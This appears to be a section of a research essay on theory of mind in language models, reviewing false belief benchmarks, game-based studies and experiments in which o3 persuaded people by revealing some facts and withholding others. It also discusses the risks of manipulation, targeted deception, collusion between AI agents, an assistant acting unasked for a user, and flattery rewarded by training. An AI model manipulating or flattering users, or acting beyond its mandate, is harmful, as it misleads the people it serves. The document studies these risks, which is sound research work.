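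Referee 2 called the paper a "temporary snapshot", with harder tests such as FANToM in mind. FANToM asks who knows what after some characters miss part of a conversation. The authors replied that rigorous testing and human validation were more important in a fast-moving field. *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives newer scores on a test whose question types match FANToM's. The test's strictest measure requires a model to answer every variant of a question correctly. The highest score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and people scored 87.5.

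The referee was right that the results would soon be out of date. Models have closed most of the gap with people on this test, though people still answer far more consistently across its variants. GPT-5.5 is no longer current either, since OpenAI now recommends GPT-6 models as replacements for its older ones.

Work on open models is easier to repeat. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues criticise the field's reliance on a few closed models and rerun earlier false belief research on 41 open-weight ones. They find that 34% are sensitive to what a character would know, and that larger models are more sensitive. A result from one or two leading models is a poor guide to language models in general.

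Researchers have also compared models with people using games instead of stories. In one game, Sohail and colleagues had the player act as an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player's expectations. GPT-4.1 earned significantly less than people when the researchers asked only for its choice, but did about as well as people when they had it predict the employer's move first. GPT-5 matched people without this prediction step, and did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors.

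The conditions were not equal. People had at most four seconds for each choice in the first game and three in the second, while GPT-5 is built to reason before it answers. Its win shows that it can outplay people who have to decide quickly, but people with more time might have done better.

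## What does the result add to arguments about manipulation and alignment?

Games like these come closer than stories do to the reason some people worry about theory of mind in AI, which is that a model could use what it infers about people to influence them. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A model can work out what people believe and want.
2. It can do this for the person it is talking to as well as for characters in a story.
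3. It chooses its words in the light of what it has worked out.
4. Words chosen this way change what people think or do.

If all four steps hold, the model could be a better teacher or a better manipulator, depending on what it or its owner is trying to achieve. Strachan's paper offers evidence only for the first step, and only from test questions.

### Kosinski's warning

In a WIRED column in autumn 2024, Steven Levy discussed Michal Kosinski's research and quoted his warning that language models could become better at "educating, influencing, and manipulating us". Levy cited Strachan's paper as apparent support for Kosinski's findings.

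The result gives these arguments real but narrow support. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave language models 40 false belief tasks. Models published before 2020 solved almost none, the first version of GPT-3 solved about 40%, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds do. Strachan's team then found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored near the maximum on false belief, which fits that trend. But Kosinski also suggests that theory of mind itself may have emerged in the models and warns about what they could do with it, while Strachan's team claims neither.

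Strachan's caveat to Dolan concerns the third step. He said there was no evidence yet that models use such inferences when dealing with people. He hoped to study the limits of these abilities in natural interactions, and how an AI that appears to have theory of mind affects its users' behaviour and judgements. A model could affect users without having theory of mind, since people may confide in a chatbot that only seems to understand them.

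Levy holds that it matters only whether a system behaves as if it had theory of mind. For manipulation, that is mostly right, because someone whom a chatbot has talked out of their savings is no better off if the program had no concept of belief. But the behaviour has to be relevant to manipulation. The models Strachan tested answered questions about characters, while a manipulator has to decide what to say to a person who can respond.

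### Predicting rock without playing paper

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, name Strachan's paper among several that test models by passive question answering. They say such tests measure literal theory of mind, which is predicting correctly what another will do, but not functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own actions to that prediction. Psychologists can usually assume that people who predict well will act on their predictions. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume this of language models, and they call most current theory of mind benchmarks "broken" for that reason.

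One example is a 100-round game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always plays the same move. If that move is rock, the best reply is always paper. The open-weight models tested first predicted rock nearly every time, yet several chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. Mixing moves this way is sound against an unknown opponent, but it misses easy wins against this one.

The researchers scored a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and measured how far each model fell short of the best possible play. A player who chooses at random falls short by an average of 1 point per round.

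| Player | Correct predictions | Shortfall per round | Shortfall if it had acted on its predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| LLaMA2-70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |
| Simple table-based program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

LLaMA2-70B, from a model family that Strachan's team also tested, did barely better than random play. Mixtral still fell short by 0.643 when the researchers put its own prediction into the prompt, and LLaMA3-70B fell short by 0.238 even when they told it the opponent's actual next move.

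A prediction score of 97% here requires no theory of mind, though. A program built to predict the next word will continue a long run of "rock", and a simple program that counts past moves does just as well. The experiment shows that a model can predict correctly and fail to use the prediction, but it doesn't show that GPT-4, which these experiments left out, would fail to use what it infers about beliefs.

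The DeepSeek reasoning model reversed the pattern: it was better at playing than at predicting its opponents' moves. It was less reliable against opponents that responded to its moves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, it predicted 88.9% of such an opponent's moves but still fell short by 4.789 points per round, compared with 0.248 for the simple program.

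Other researchers have adopted the distinction between literal and functional competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites Strachan's paper for human-level test answers, then stresses the gap between the two. But Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction alone is enough when a person makes the decisions. A scammer could ask a model what a victim probably believes, then write the message without further help. Strachan's result therefore bears more directly on that kind of misuse than on a model that manipulates people by itself.

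### Newer models that have to act

GPT-5's results in the study by Sohail and colleagues suggest that the gap may be closing in simple games. Harder tasks still expose it.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, in simulated households. The AI agents differed in which rooms they could enter and what they knew, and they could send only a few messages. In one task, an agent that knew which cabinet to use told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one. At the end of each task, the researchers asked the agents what their partners knew.

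On the harder half of the tasks, the models answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly but completed only 3.3% to 8.3% of the tasks, with both figures averaged over single attempts. No model completed any of these tasks in all three attempts.

The way the researchers made the hard tasks explains part of the gap between stating what a partner knows and acting on it. They used a program to write new tasks from examples, and leading models had failed 90% of the examples for the hard set, compared with 80% for the standard set. On the standard set, the gap disappeared for some models. Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of the tasks but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. The hard set therefore shows that researchers can find situations where models state what a partner knows and fail to act on it, but not how common those situations are.

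*ToMAS* (2026) repeats the zero score without these qualifications, though it notes that the evidence for the gap comes from abstract games, isolated questions and simulated households. None of these experiments involved influencing a person.

### Persuading people without finding out what they think

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested influence with a game in which the respondent has to change someone's choice. They cite Strachan's paper as an example of tests in which the respondent mostly observes.

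A persuader wants a target to pick proposal A over B and C. The target knows only some of the proposals' effects and starts out preferring C. Two facts will persuade the target to choose A, but a target who learns everything will choose B. A good persuader therefore finds out what the target knows and values, then reveals some facts and holds back others. In half the conditions, the researchers told the persuader what the target knew and valued, and in the other half the persuader had to ask.

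Each target was a bot that responded only to relevant facts, a person playing a role with assigned preferences, or a person with their own preferences. The persuaders were people or o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025.

| Target | Persuader's information about the target | o3 succeeded | People succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bot | Had to ask | 6% | 29% |
| Bot | Given | 65% | 22% |
| Person in a role | Had to ask | 51% | 34% |
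| Person in a role | Given | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own views | Had to ask | 43% | 37% |
| Person with own views | Given | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out what the bot knew and wanted, it did no better than a persuader revealing facts at random. It revealed about twice as many facts as people did and asked fewer questions. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that o3 lacks a causal understanding of other minds, but they acknowledge that o3's difficulty with long plans or with an unhelpful bot could also explain the result.

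Yet o3 persuaded real people at least as well as human persuaders did, though its lead was statistically significant only when it had the information about the target. When it had to discover the views of role-playing targets, it asked an average of 0.4 questions per game and still won half the games. People volunteer information, and they may respond to a stream of arguments that would not work on the bot.

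I think this weakens the case for concern about models' theory of mind, but not about their influence on people. A model can evidently persuade people without first working out what they think, so a poor score on Strachan's tests would be little reassurance.

The 94% result suggests a more specific risk, which is that a chatbot with a user's profile or past conversations may not need to infer much. But that figure comes from only 18 games, and o3's improvement when given the information was no longer significant after the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games.

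Not all of this persuasion was manipulation. The role-playing targets' final choices always served their assigned preferences at least as well as the bot's choice would have, and in 19% of games served them better. Some games had an outcome that suited both sides.

### The same inferences in a helpful assistant

Safety researchers have also cited Strachan's paper more directly. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, cites it as evidence that GPT-4 performs comparably to adults on some standard tasks, such as false belief and irony. That is accurate, and Nguyen adds that most models still fail harder tests.

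Nguyen's survey then lists risks that better theory of mind might bring, including invasion of privacy, more targeted deception and collusion between AI agents. Nguyen bases these on other research, such as a study in which models inferred the age, gender and education of a text's author rather than the author's beliefs or intentions. Nguyen mostly says that advanced theory of mind "might" or "could" make each problem worse, which is about as much as the evidence supports. Strachan's paper supports the premise that models do well on some tests, and Nguyen calls for evaluations in more realistic settings, such as personal assistants.

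Street's *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) gives the fullest account of the benefits, though it doesn't cite Strachan's paper. Alignment means making AI systems behave according to human values, which is difficult partly because people rarely say exactly what they want. Someone who asks for help with a tax return may want an adviser, a completed form or a lesson in how taxes work. An assistant that can infer which of these the person wants is more useful and less likely to pursue the wrong goal. It could also pitch an explanation at the user's level, or refuse a request when it recognises a harmful intention.

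These benefits depend on the same untested steps as the dangers. Street notes that an assistant must both infer correctly and act suitably on the inference. A mistake could harm the user if the assistant can act on its own, for example by sending a resignation letter for someone who was only complaining about their boss. If models can't yet use their inferences reliably, that limits their ability to help users as much as their ability to manipulate them.

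Better inference wouldn't determine which of the two a model becomes. Street points out that children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops, but that ringleaders among school bullies have better theory of mind than their followers and victims. In her most useful example, which involves no malice, a voter wants to choose the candidate who would do most for the community but enjoys answers that leave their political biases alone. An assistant that understands the voter well could challenge those biases tactfully or flatter them more effectively. Training that rewards answers people like may favour flattery, and understanding the voter more accurately would then make the problem worse.
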